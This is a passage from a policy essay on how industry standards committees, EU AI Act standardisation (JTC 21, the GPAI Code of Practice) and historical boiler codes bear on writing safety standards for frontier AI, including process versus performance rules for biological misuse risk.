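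A neutral member can improve on this, even without knowing which proposal is better, by letting the firms argue for a while, so that poor proposals drop out, and then tossing a coin to break the deadlock. In the same example, it is best to step in when delay has used up 11% of the value if winning is worth twice as much as losing, or 6% if it is worth four times as much. A government deadline can have the same effect, provided that an agency will choose the rule itself if the industry has not agreed by then.

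The model assumes that both firms prefer either proposal to having no standard. That is reasonable for plugs and file formats, but often false for safety rules. Aster would rather have no rule than 4 weeks of testing, so it gains from every month the committee spends arguing over that proposal and never needs to concede. A deadline helps only if a strict default takes effect when it passes, because if the default is no rule, Aster can avoid the 4 weeks of testing by stalling.

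Simcoe also measured delay in practice, at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF takes no formal votes. The chair of a working group judges whether the group has reached "rough consensus" and asks for last comments, and a steering group reviews the draft and hears appeals. Companies joined in large numbers as the internet became a business, and the private sector's share of participants rose from 55% in 1993 to 80% by late 2001, according to an early version of his paper, Simcoe (2008).

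A later version, *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010), analyses drafts submitted to the IETF between 1993 and 2003. Proposed standards took 774 days on average, while documents that the IETF published without endorsing took 595. Both kinds go through the same process, often in the same working group, but firms have much less at stake in a document the IETF doesn't endorse. The 595 days therefore give a rough idea of how long the technical work takes by itself.

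Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added about 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the unendorsed documents. The 30-point rise that Simcoe reports for the 1990s therefore added about eight months. When he compared documents only with others from the same working group, the estimate fell to 5.4 days per point, or a little over five months for the whole rise. Standards with academic or non-profit authors had about five months of extra delay in the main estimate, perhaps because such authors have less to bargain with. These were compatibility standards, so a safety committee with members who want no rule at all could take even longer.

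### When firms misuse the committee

Firms can misuse a standards committee to shut out a rival or to keep a requirement weak. American courts have been much better at punishing the first.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association writes and many states and cities adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic pipe for electrical wiring and asked the association to approve it alongside steel. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. They paid for the recruits to attend, told them where to sit and directed them by walkie-talkie. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed, but the association's board rejected the appeal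 because the steel makers had broken no rules, even though they had got round them.

The Supreme Court refused to shield Allied Tube from antitrust law, and a jury's award of $3.8 million, which the law tripled, stood. The case raised a real safety question, since burning plastic pipe might release toxic fumes in a tall building, but none of the recruits spoke about it at the meeting. Open membership had made the vote easy to buy, which is one reason standards bodies limit each interest's share of the seats.

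In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a few well-placed people harmed Hydrolevel's business without any vote. The society's boiler code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, and Hydrolevel sold a new version with a short delay. An executive of McDonnell & Miller was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code, and he drafted a letter asking the society about devices with a delay. The society's staff passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, who had helped to plan it. He wrote a reply suggesting that such devices were unsafe, which the society sent on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller then used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

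The Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although the society had gained nothing from the scheme. The justices reasoned that it had let these men speak in its name and was best placed to prevent the abuse. The case also shows that a committee keeps its power after it publishes a standard, because someone has to interpret the wording. AI testing standards will raise many questions of interpretation, some in the week before a launch, and many of the people able to answer them will work for competitors of the company asking.

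The dispute over table saws was about a weak requirement. Around 1999 an American inventor, Stephen Gass, built a saw that senses contact with skin and stops the blade within about five milliseconds. Major manufacturers declined to license it. The industry's safety standard, published by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), later required better guards but not automatic stopping, and proposals to require it did not reach consensus. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that table saw blades caused about 4,700 amputations in 2015. Gass and his colleagues petitioned the commission for a mandatory rule in 2003, but it had not adopted one by the end of 2024.

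The manufacturers had arguments beyond saving money. The device made saws more expensive and could stop a blade by mistake. Gass's company also held patents on it, so a rule requiring the technology might have given one firm control of the market. ISO and ANSI both have procedures for asking a patent holder to promise licences on reasonable terms. Even so, the manufacturers chose designs that left a known and severe injury common, and people who used the saws bore most of the harm.

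Gass's company sued the manufacturers under antitrust law. In 2015 a federal appeals court let its boycott claim proceed but dismissed its claims about the standard, because the standard had not kept Gass's saws off the market, even though it did not require other saws to have the same protection. Antitrust law, which also makes AI developers nervous about cooperating on safety, gives an excluded competitor a reason and a right to sue. A person injured because a committee chose a lenient rule usually has no comparable claim against the committee.

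Limits on industry seats do not solve this either. ANSI's safety criterion allows at most four manufacturers on a committee of twelve. If all eight outsiders vote for a stricter rule, they have exactly the two-thirds they need to pass it. If one of them abstains, the other seven have only 64% of the eleven votes cast, and the four manufacturers can block the rule by voting against it.

### Private and public rules compared

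These disputes cannot show whether private standards are usually weaker than government ones, because committees that do their job don't end up in court. Ross Cheit made a fairer comparison in *Setting Safety Standards* (1990), pairing private standards with government rules on the same hazards in grain elevators, wood stoves, gas heaters and aviation fire safety. He did not find the private standards uniformly laxer.

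The case of grain elevators best matches the critics' account. Grain dust can explode, and the grain trade had a lot of influence on the private committee that wrote the fire code. After explosions killed dozens of people in December 1977, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration worked on its own rule, which took ten years, partly because the White House budget office resisted it. The rule required companies to remove dust more than an eighth of an inch deep from the most dangerous areas, a limit an inspector can check with a ruler.

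With wood stoves the positions were reversed. UL put stoves through detailed performance tests, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission mainly required manufacturers to give buyers information, such as how far to place the stove from a wall. UL also had reason to be careful because insurers and building inspectors relied on its mark.

Gas heaters without a chimney can use up the oxygen in a closed room. In 1978 the commission proposed to ban them but settled for requiring a device that shuts the heater off when oxygen runs low. It later withdrew that rule because the private standard included the same requirement. The industry had recently faced a ban, so crediting the standard to self-regulation alone would be misleading.

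Cheit traced much of the difference to how each side works. Private committees tended to act earlier, rely on engineers' judgement and keep revising. Agencies tended to act after accidents and write a single rule that had to survive lawsuits and political review. That made them slow, but it let them impose costs that an industry committee would have refused. Four pairs are too few to show which sector is stricter on average, but they suggest what to examine in a new case.

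The wood-stove case is the encouraging one for SAFA, because the engineers who know the hazard could write demanding tests and revise them often. But insurers and inspectors gave stove makers a reason to pass UL's tests, and an AI developer that disliked a SAFA test would not yet face that pressure.

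## What limited public involvement costs

The insurers and building inspectors who relied on UL's mark also roughly represented the people who lived in houses with wood stoves. A committee of AI developers has no similar group to represent the public, and most of the people its rules should protect have no seat on it. Whether this makes the rules worse or only less democratic depends on the part of the safety standard.

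### What reduces a risk, and how much risk to accept

Suppose a developer can choose between two filters that block questions about pathogens. Specialists estimate that with the looser filter, the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping somebody start an outbreak, and with the stricter one, 1 in 10,000. But the stricter filter also blocks a fifth of vaccine researchers' legitimate questions. Expertise alone can't settle which filter to choose, because the choice depends on how much delay to vaccine research is acceptable in exchange for a smaller chance of an outbreak, and on whose losses count. The developer earns money from the questions its model answers and would bear a tiny share of the harm from an outbreak.

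The European Union's AI Act leaves the same kind of choice open. Article 9 requires the risk that remains in a high-risk AI system to be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Fairness raises a similar problem. Roberts and Ziosi point out that no universal formula makes a language model fair, that discrimination law varies between countries, and that a fairer model may be less accurate.

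The public therefore has a strong claim to help decide how much risk to accept, and a weaker one to help decide how to reduce it. But outsiders sometimes know things that the experts don't. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, British government scientists expected radioactive caesium to stop contaminating sheep on the Cumbrian hills within weeks. They based this on its behaviour in clay soils, but in the acid peat of the hills it kept passing into the grass. The last restrictions on the sheep ended in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that they had spotted practical mistakes in the scientists' work, such as an experiment that fenced in hill sheep, which do badly in confinement.

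Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, noticed that face-detection software could not find her face. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

These cases support a good complaints procedure, a more modest step than public votes on technical questions. The farmers and Buolamwini needed a way to report what they had seen, and somebody with a duty to act on it. Personal experience helps less with the worst risks of frontier AI, because few people have suffered the harm yet. The most useful outsiders for those risks may be virologists or hospital engineers. But a complaints procedure gives people no say in how much risk they run. To have that say, they need some power over the decision, directly or through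 a government.

Defenders of private standards can reply that good results make a rule legitimate, even if few people wrote it. Political scientists, following Fritz Scharpf, call this output legitimacy. Airline passengers have never voted on wing inspection rules, but they accept them because planes rarely crash.

This is a good answer when failures are visible and common enough to count. When catastrophes are rare, a bad rule can look like a good one for a long time. A standard that allowed a 1% chance of catastrophe each year would have a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. A standard ten times as safe would have a 99% chance, so the public could learn very little from a clean decade about which standard it had. People would also have to agree on what counts as a good result, and the vaccine researchers might be unhappy with the stricter filter.

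### How Europe handed the choice to a committee

Europe's AI standards are the best test of these arguments so far, because a private committee is writing rules that have legal effect and involve questions of rights. Since 1985 the EU has generally limited its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, to write these standards, and it amended the request in 2025. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), set up in 2021, is responsible for the work.

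A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested. Once CEN and CENELEC finish it, the Commission reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

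Harmonised standards used to deal with matters such as whether a toy is flammable. Academics cited in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, say the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights. According to the policy article *Standardised bias?*, a standards body arguably lacks the legitimacy to settle questions about these rights itself, but it may never find consensus among people with opposed interests.

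The European Commission provides some public control. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, it said that seven officials follow the standards committee, JTC 21, as observers without a vote. The Commission reviews finished standards with help from its research centre, and the European Parliament or a member state can object after a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal. But the Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the law. In its checklist, it also tells standards writers to avoid interpreting legal requirements. Since the law doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, this instruction gives the committee a reason not to set one either, and the choice may fall to the company assessing its own product.

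### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched for them, mostly on LinkedIn. It found 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

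The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every name. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) puts the number above 300. If the higher figure is right, the search missed more than half of the committee. The list may also over-represent consultants, who have more reason than civil servants to advertise their work on LinkedIn.

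The European Commission has changed its account of who takes part. In January 2025 it accepted that most participants came from industry, but said that civil society was better represented than in other safety work. Its later reply to the Ombudsman cited a survey, launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The reply does not give the number of responses or define "independents", who could include self-employed consultants with industry clients. The survey results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access.

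Neither count shows who has a majority. The national committees are better evidence, because national delegations hold the votes on JTC 21 and some countries publish their committee lists. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French members and two of the 89 British members. ANSI's usual one-third limit for safety committees would rule out these industry majorities.

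A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries supporting the same point before it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed on, but they also had a say in forming it.

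The Commission argues that industry needs a prominent role because it has the technical knowledge and will use the standards. It also rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a fair objection to banning people with conflicts, but a committee could require experts to name their employers and consultants to name their clients without excluding any of them.

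### What it costs to take part

The EU recognises four organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms in standards work. All four follow JTC 21 but cannot vote. The European Commission gives the trade union confederation, ETUC, an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, from machinery to AI. That is roughly half the top salary that Mueller and Yoo report for one new AI PhD. The consumer organisation, ANEC, receives €1.37 million and has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while the environmental organisation mostly observes.

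Other participants usually join through their national standards body, which may charge a fee, and they pay for their own travel. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. Much of the debate also takes place at ISO and the IEC, where the four European organisations have no automatic right to attend. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. Anyone who wanted to influence these standards early would have to follow two sets of meetings.

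This is partly because the committee is short of people, not only because of deliberate exclusion. James Davenport, a British academic, leads its working group on data and bias. In his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, he asked readers to seek a nomination from their national body or send him papers, and marked the section on measuring bias "help welcomed". An official on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. With so few people writing, one well-prepared consumer advocate can have more influence than the advocates' small numbers suggest, and civil society participants said they had improved the drafts.

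A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is the clearest sign that the narrow membership affected the content. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committees said large American companies wanted Europe to adopt the standard for the AI Act's rules on quality management. But the standard treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition, a company could have weighed harm to people against its own lost profit. The expert said nobody on the international committee had challenged this definition until Europeans tried to use it in regulation.

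The European Commission also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, so the criticism does not rest on one anonymous source. The episode supports the view that outsiders catch mistakes even in drafting that looks technical. But a law that named the people to protect and a public authority that could refuse the standard were enough to stop it, without a larger public vote.

### The law that waited for its standards

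The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but JTC 21 missed that date. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 alone delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of stalling but offered no proof. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together. Some of the underlying science was also immature. So a committee with little public involvement can still be slow, and wider participation was probably not the main cause of the delay.

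The effort to speed up standards reduced public involvement further. Like ISO, CEN and CENELEC normally put a draft out for comment and then hold a formal vote. In October 2025 they decided that some AI standards could skip the formal vote if the comment round went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would leave comments on those drafts until the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. Anyone could still object to a draft, but companies might follow the first version for years before the objection had any effect.

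Even this was too late for the original timetable. Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Lawmakers blamed the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new dates will not move automatically if the committee is late again.

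The postponement will have effects after it ends, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. If in November 2027 a company starts selling software that rejects job applicants, it may never have to meet the new requirements for that product. The applicants had almost no say in the committee, but they bear some of the consequences of its delay. Companies could have complied without harmonised standards, so postponing the law was a political choice, though it would have been harder to defend if the standards had been ready.

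By December 2026 the Commission had cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, on quality management. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it covers a provider's internal procedures under Article 17. A Luxembourg government fact sheet on Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. Most of the 11 published by June 2025 had come from ISO and the IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The dates in the table come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

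| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted July 2026, in force October 2026 | Yes, for Article 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Out for comment from May 2026 | Not yet |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Out for comment from May 2026; publication forecast for January 2027 | Not yet |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Out for comment from May 2026; publication forecast for May 2027 | Not yet |

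The draft on risk management is the natural place for any guidance on acceptable risk, and it has no legal effect yet.

### Paying to read the law

People can hardly object to a rule they cannot read, and standards bodies have traditionally sold their standards. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have weakened that practice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued the supplier of the crushed stone beneath a Dublin youth centre that had cracked. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the European standard for such stone, and the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, although a private body writes it and companies need not follow it.

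The next case, *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), began when two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court of Justice ruled that citizens' interest in seeing the law outweighed those interests, and that the Commission should have disclosed the standards.

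The European Commission reads the two judgments as giving the public access only to standards it has cited, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it. On that reading, everybody should now be able to read EN 18286, but the drafts, minutes and experts' written contributions behind it can stay private. Citizens would therefore gain the right to read a standard only once they can no longer change it.

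In October 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would make harmonised standards free online, about 3,650 of them according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*. It would also strengthen the duty to include civil society and academics, and cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it. But if free access reduces a standards body's sales, the body may come to depend more on its members' fees, which the largest members can most easily afford.

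Corporate Europe Observatory had also complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy around JTC 21. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### A code written by independent experts

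The EU used a different procedure for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, to write a Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, and the AI Office received 430 submissions. The chairs published successive drafts under their own names. They took a little over nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025, whereas JTC 21 took almost 41 months to get from the Commission's request to its first cited standard.

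The consultation was wide, but access was unequal. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that other participants were not present. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every developer of the most capable models must assess to a list of further risks to consider. It also gave developers more ways to avoid an outside evaluation. Companies had lobbied for a lighter code, and civil society groups protested against the changes. Outsiders can see what changed by comparing the published drafts, but they cannot tell from them whose argument persuaded the chairs. In JTC 21, outsiders cannot trace even the changes.

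SAFA's three founders all signed the Code, as did Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Like any developer that doesn't sign, Meta must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the law.

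The Code is more specific than the Act, but parts of it still need interpreting. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), each developer must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. The report identifies this measure as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

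The Code leaves much of the decision about acceptable risk to the developers. Each signatory writes its own criteria for when a model's risk is acceptable and has to justify them to the AI Office. So even a publicly convened group of independent experts did not set the level of acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, which is more than an outsider can do with a purely voluntary safety framework.

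The comparison shows that a public body can get detailed rules written quickly, with named authors and visible drafts. It is much weaker evidence about strictness, because the Code covers the most capable models, while JTC 21 is writing for particular uses such as hiring and most of its standards are unfinished. Signatures are also little evidence of strictness, since companies may have signed because the Code was reasonable or because it added little to what they were already doing. Nobody can yet compare a private and a public AI rule on the same hazard, as Ross Cheit did for wood stoves.

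### Public seats on SAFA

SAFA could follow the Code in naming its drafters and publishing its drafts. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, go further. They want a frontier AI body to reserve seats for public interest groups and allied governments, protect funding for assessments of issues such as privacy, and bar AI companies from funding the definition of "safe". In their view, people will not trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores the public's worries about jobs, privacy and inequality.

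Seats alone would not achieve this. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, yet Nguyen and colleagues report concern that public members' conflicts of interest can gradually shift the board's priorities. ETUC and ANEC can take part in European standards work, but they have neither the votes nor the staff of a large company. They are also unelected. A consumer group and a privacy charity may disagree about the two pathogen filters, and neither can claim to speak for everyone who might catch the disease.

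An elected government has a better claim to choose the level of risk, but one no longer oversees SAFA's planners. The next best arrangement would have specialists design the tests and a panel on which AI companies have no majority choose the threshold. The panel would need its own budget and the specialists' full estimates, including what researchers and other users would lose under a stricter threshold. It should also have to publish its reasons before developers know whether their next models will pass.

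## What a standard can say while the science is unsettled

A panel can choose a danger threshold for SAFA only if specialists have a test that measures the danger. Engineers had such tests for steam boilers, so they could write safety rules in inches and pounds. The tests for the worst risks of frontier AI are new and quickly become outdated, which limits the kind of rule a committee can write.

### Design, performance and process

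A design requirement specifies how to build something. For example, a boiler's plates must be at least half an inch thick. A performance requirement specifies a test the product must pass, such as a boiler holding water at one and a half times its working pressure without leaking. A process requirement specifies a procedure, such as having an inspector look inside the boiler every year and record any defects.

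An AI standard could set design, performance or process requirements. A design requirement might be that developers remove papers on engineering viruses from a model's training data. A performance requirement might be that the model's filters block 99% of a secret set of dangerous questions. A process requirement might be that the developer test for dangerous abilities before each release and record the results.

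Inspectors can easily check a design requirement, such as a minimum plate thickness, but it helps only if thicker plates prevent explosions, and it discourages engineers from looking for a better method. A performance requirement lets engineers choose the method, but it works only if the test resembles the actual danger. A process requirement needs neither a known remedy nor a valid test. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who study regulation, argued in 2003 that such rules suit industries where firms differ widely and regulators cannot easily measure the harm. However, a firm can follow the required procedure faithfully and still sell something dangerous.

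### How boilers got their numbers

Steam boilers exploded often enough for engineers to learn from the wreckage. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (Scientific American, 1881) cites insurance records of 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States in the previous year. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, more than 2,000 boilers exploded during the 1880s, and the country had about 100,000 boilers by 1890. On average, therefore, at least one boiler in 500 exploded each year.

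In 1905 an explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state soon adopted rules that included limits on steam pressure. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 to write a national code and published the code in 1915. Some manufacturers opposed such limits, and one Philadelphia engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company.

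ASME's committee had a lot of evidence to work with. Between 1866 and 1920, inspectors for the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company examined the inside of boilers 3.8 million times and found 5.5 million defects, about 600,000 of which they considered dangerous (Cook, *A Century as a Jurisdiction*). In 1888 the company also wrote standards based on its experience, and the boiler makers' association adopted them a year later (Brennan, *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*). An insurance engineer sat on the committee alongside two professors, a steel producer and two boiler manufacturers.

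Engineers also understood why boilers burst. Steam pushes outwards on the plates, and the strain grows with the pressure and the boiler's width. The code's basic formula for the highest permitted pressure was

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

where S is the strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate, E is the strength of the seam as a share of the plate's strength, R is the boiler's inside radius, and F is the factor of safety. Take a boiler with half-inch plates, a radius of 30 inches, steel that tears at 55,000 pounds per square inch, and a seam 90% as strong as the plate. It should burst at 825 pounds per square inch. ASME set F at 5 for new boilers, so the owner could run this one at no more than 165.

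The safety factor of five allowed for rust, flawed steel and careless operators. California, which adopted the code in 1917, accepted a factor of 4.5 for many boilers already in use. But it required a larger margin when inspectors knew less about a boiler. Boilers of unknown age with overlapping seams needed a factor of 5.5, because inspectors could not see the cracks that formed in the seams.

Deaths from boiler explosions fell sharply over the twentieth century, although early estimates differ. *Standards Setting in the United States*, a chapter in a 1992 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives an average of 1,400 explosions a year before the code and credits its adoption with virtually eliminating them. Cook gives 300 to 400 violent explosions a year in the early 1900s, with 400 to 500 deaths. The higher figure may include less violent failures. Boilers and other pressure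 vessels killed 14 people in 2000 and 12 in 2001, according to ES Magazine's *Boiler injuries increase in 2001*. That count covers more kinds of equipment than the early ones, and the American population had more than tripled by then.

The code was only part of the reason boilers became safer. Steel replaced wrought iron, manufacturers began to weld boiler drums and X-ray the welds, electric motors replaced steam engines in factories, and states made inspection compulsory. By the 1990s, the leading causes of boiler incidents were low water, operator error and poor maintenance, according to the National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997). A formula for plate thickness does little to address these causes.

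France had adopted a numerical rule much earlier, with far less evidence. In *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, Fressoz quotes a formula from an official circular of 1828: t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3, where t is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d is the diameter in centimetres and n is the pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre wide running at five atmospheres needed plates 10.2 millimetres thick. No boiler had yet caused an accident in France when the government began to regulate them in 1823, and many of the academicians who advised it had never handled the equipment. They compensated with a safety factor of ten, which required extra iron.

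The British engineer William Fairbairn thought the quality of a boiler's metal mattered more than its thickness. Britain's insurers focused on inspecting boilers and charging more for old ones, and Fressoz considers them better equipped to control the risk than the French inspectors. But the French formula set a minimum level of safety. A numerical rule can come before the science is settled if engineers know which quantity to increase.

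### What frontier AI is missing

Nobody has found an equivalent of plate thickness for frontier AI. Developers can predict fairly well how additional computing power will improve a model's text prediction, but not when the model will be able to help someone grow a virus. A factor of safety would also mean little, because a model that scores 20% on a virology exam isn't five times safer than one that scores 100%.

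There is little accident data on the most serious AI risks. The Hugging Face break-in gave security engineers an incident to study, but no AI-assisted pandemic has occurred, so nobody can calculate how often a given safeguard would fail to prevent one. Testers have examined many models, but nobody has pooled the results as Hartford's inspectors did. Nguyen and colleagues point out that testers currently get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

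In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage wants standards that define in detail what counts as "safe and secure enough" for the most capable systems. He gives the example of food safety, where rules limit contaminants, but accepts that some requirements for AI may be too hard to state precisely. The documents developers use today mostly avoid this difficulty by requiring a process.

### ISO's standards and the companies' frameworks

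ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks and its systems' effects on people, audit itself and keep improving. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave out any if it can justify doing so. ISO/IEC 23894, from the same year, gives guidance on managing AI risk, and auditors cannot certify a company against it. The guidance advises organisations to decide how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, and how to treat combinations of risks.

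The AI developers' safety frameworks are more specific about the dangers. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares 23894 and related risk standards with the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The frameworks name threats, such as biological weapons and cyber attacks, and describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards. Meta's framework ties its thresholds to decisions to stop development, withhold a model or release it. Microsoft first looks for early signs of a dangerous ability, investigates further if it finds them, and compares the risk before and after adding safeguards. General risk standards rarely include a quick first check like Microsoft's.

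But the frameworks often omit the reasoning that ISO's standards call for. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies seldom justified their thresholds or explained how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. It is also unclear whether the same level represents the same risk in different areas. A "high" cyber risk and a "high" biological risk could lead to very different numbers of expected deaths, and a reader of the framework could not compare them.

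Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. AI developers mostly describe in words the scenarios they want to avoid. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for that harm.

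| Document | What it contains | What it leaves to the company | Numerical limit on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for policies, risk and impact assessments, and internal audits | How much risk to accept and which tests to run | None |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on finding, analysing and reducing risk | Whether to follow the guidance, and how to measure and judge risk | None |
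| Developers' 2025 frameworks | Tests for named dangers, with safeguards or release decisions attached | The thresholds, the tests and any later changes | None |

A standard that combined the companies' frameworks with ISO's approach would be better than either. It would list the dangers and what developers must do if they find them, as the frameworks do, and require developers to justify their thresholds, as ISO's standards do. A company could also no longer rewrite the thresholds alone, which matters because Anthropic has since loosened its framework. But the committee would still have to decide how to test for each danger.

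### One requirement written two ways

A process rule on biological misuse might read:

> Before releasing a frontier model, the developer shall assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer shall use suitable tests, consult two outside experts and record the results. A senior executive shall sign the release decision.

Aster, the imaginary developer that wanted only one week of testing, could easily comply. It gives the model a multiple-choice biology exam, which does not show whether the model can help a beginner rescue a failed experiment. It also asks a few dangerous questions and notes that the model refuses, without checking whether it would answer if they were rephrased. One of the experts warns that the model is excellent at coaching people through laboratory work. Aster records the warning and its own disagreement, and an executive signs the form.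 An auditor would find the paperwork in order, even though the model could still help someone start an outbreak.

A performance rule would test the danger more directly:

> People without laboratory training who have a model's help shall complete a set of harmless stand-in tasks no more than 1.5 times as often as similar people who use only the internet. An independent laboratory shall run the trial.

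Under this rule, Aster's exam would not count, and the laboratory would choose how to question the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial released in February 2026, suggests how the rule might work in practice. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated that people with AI succeeded about 1.4 times as often on a typical single task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

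Those models would pass the performance rule if the tester had to prove them dangerous, because the best estimate is below 1.5 and the true effect could be zero, but they would fail if the developer had to prove them safe, because the true figure could be well above 1.5. A committee that wrote only the number into the rule would leave the hardest question, who has the burden of proof, to whoever interprets the results. A larger trial would narrow the range, but this one already took most of a summer, and Hassabis's plan gives testers up to 30 days. Developers had also released more capable models by the time the results came out.

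A pass also does not cover every attacker. The trial tested beginners, and a trained virologist might get a different kind of help from the same model. The committee would need another test for experts, but they are harder to recruit in large numbers, and harmless stand-in tasks for them would be harder to design.

### Tests that wear out

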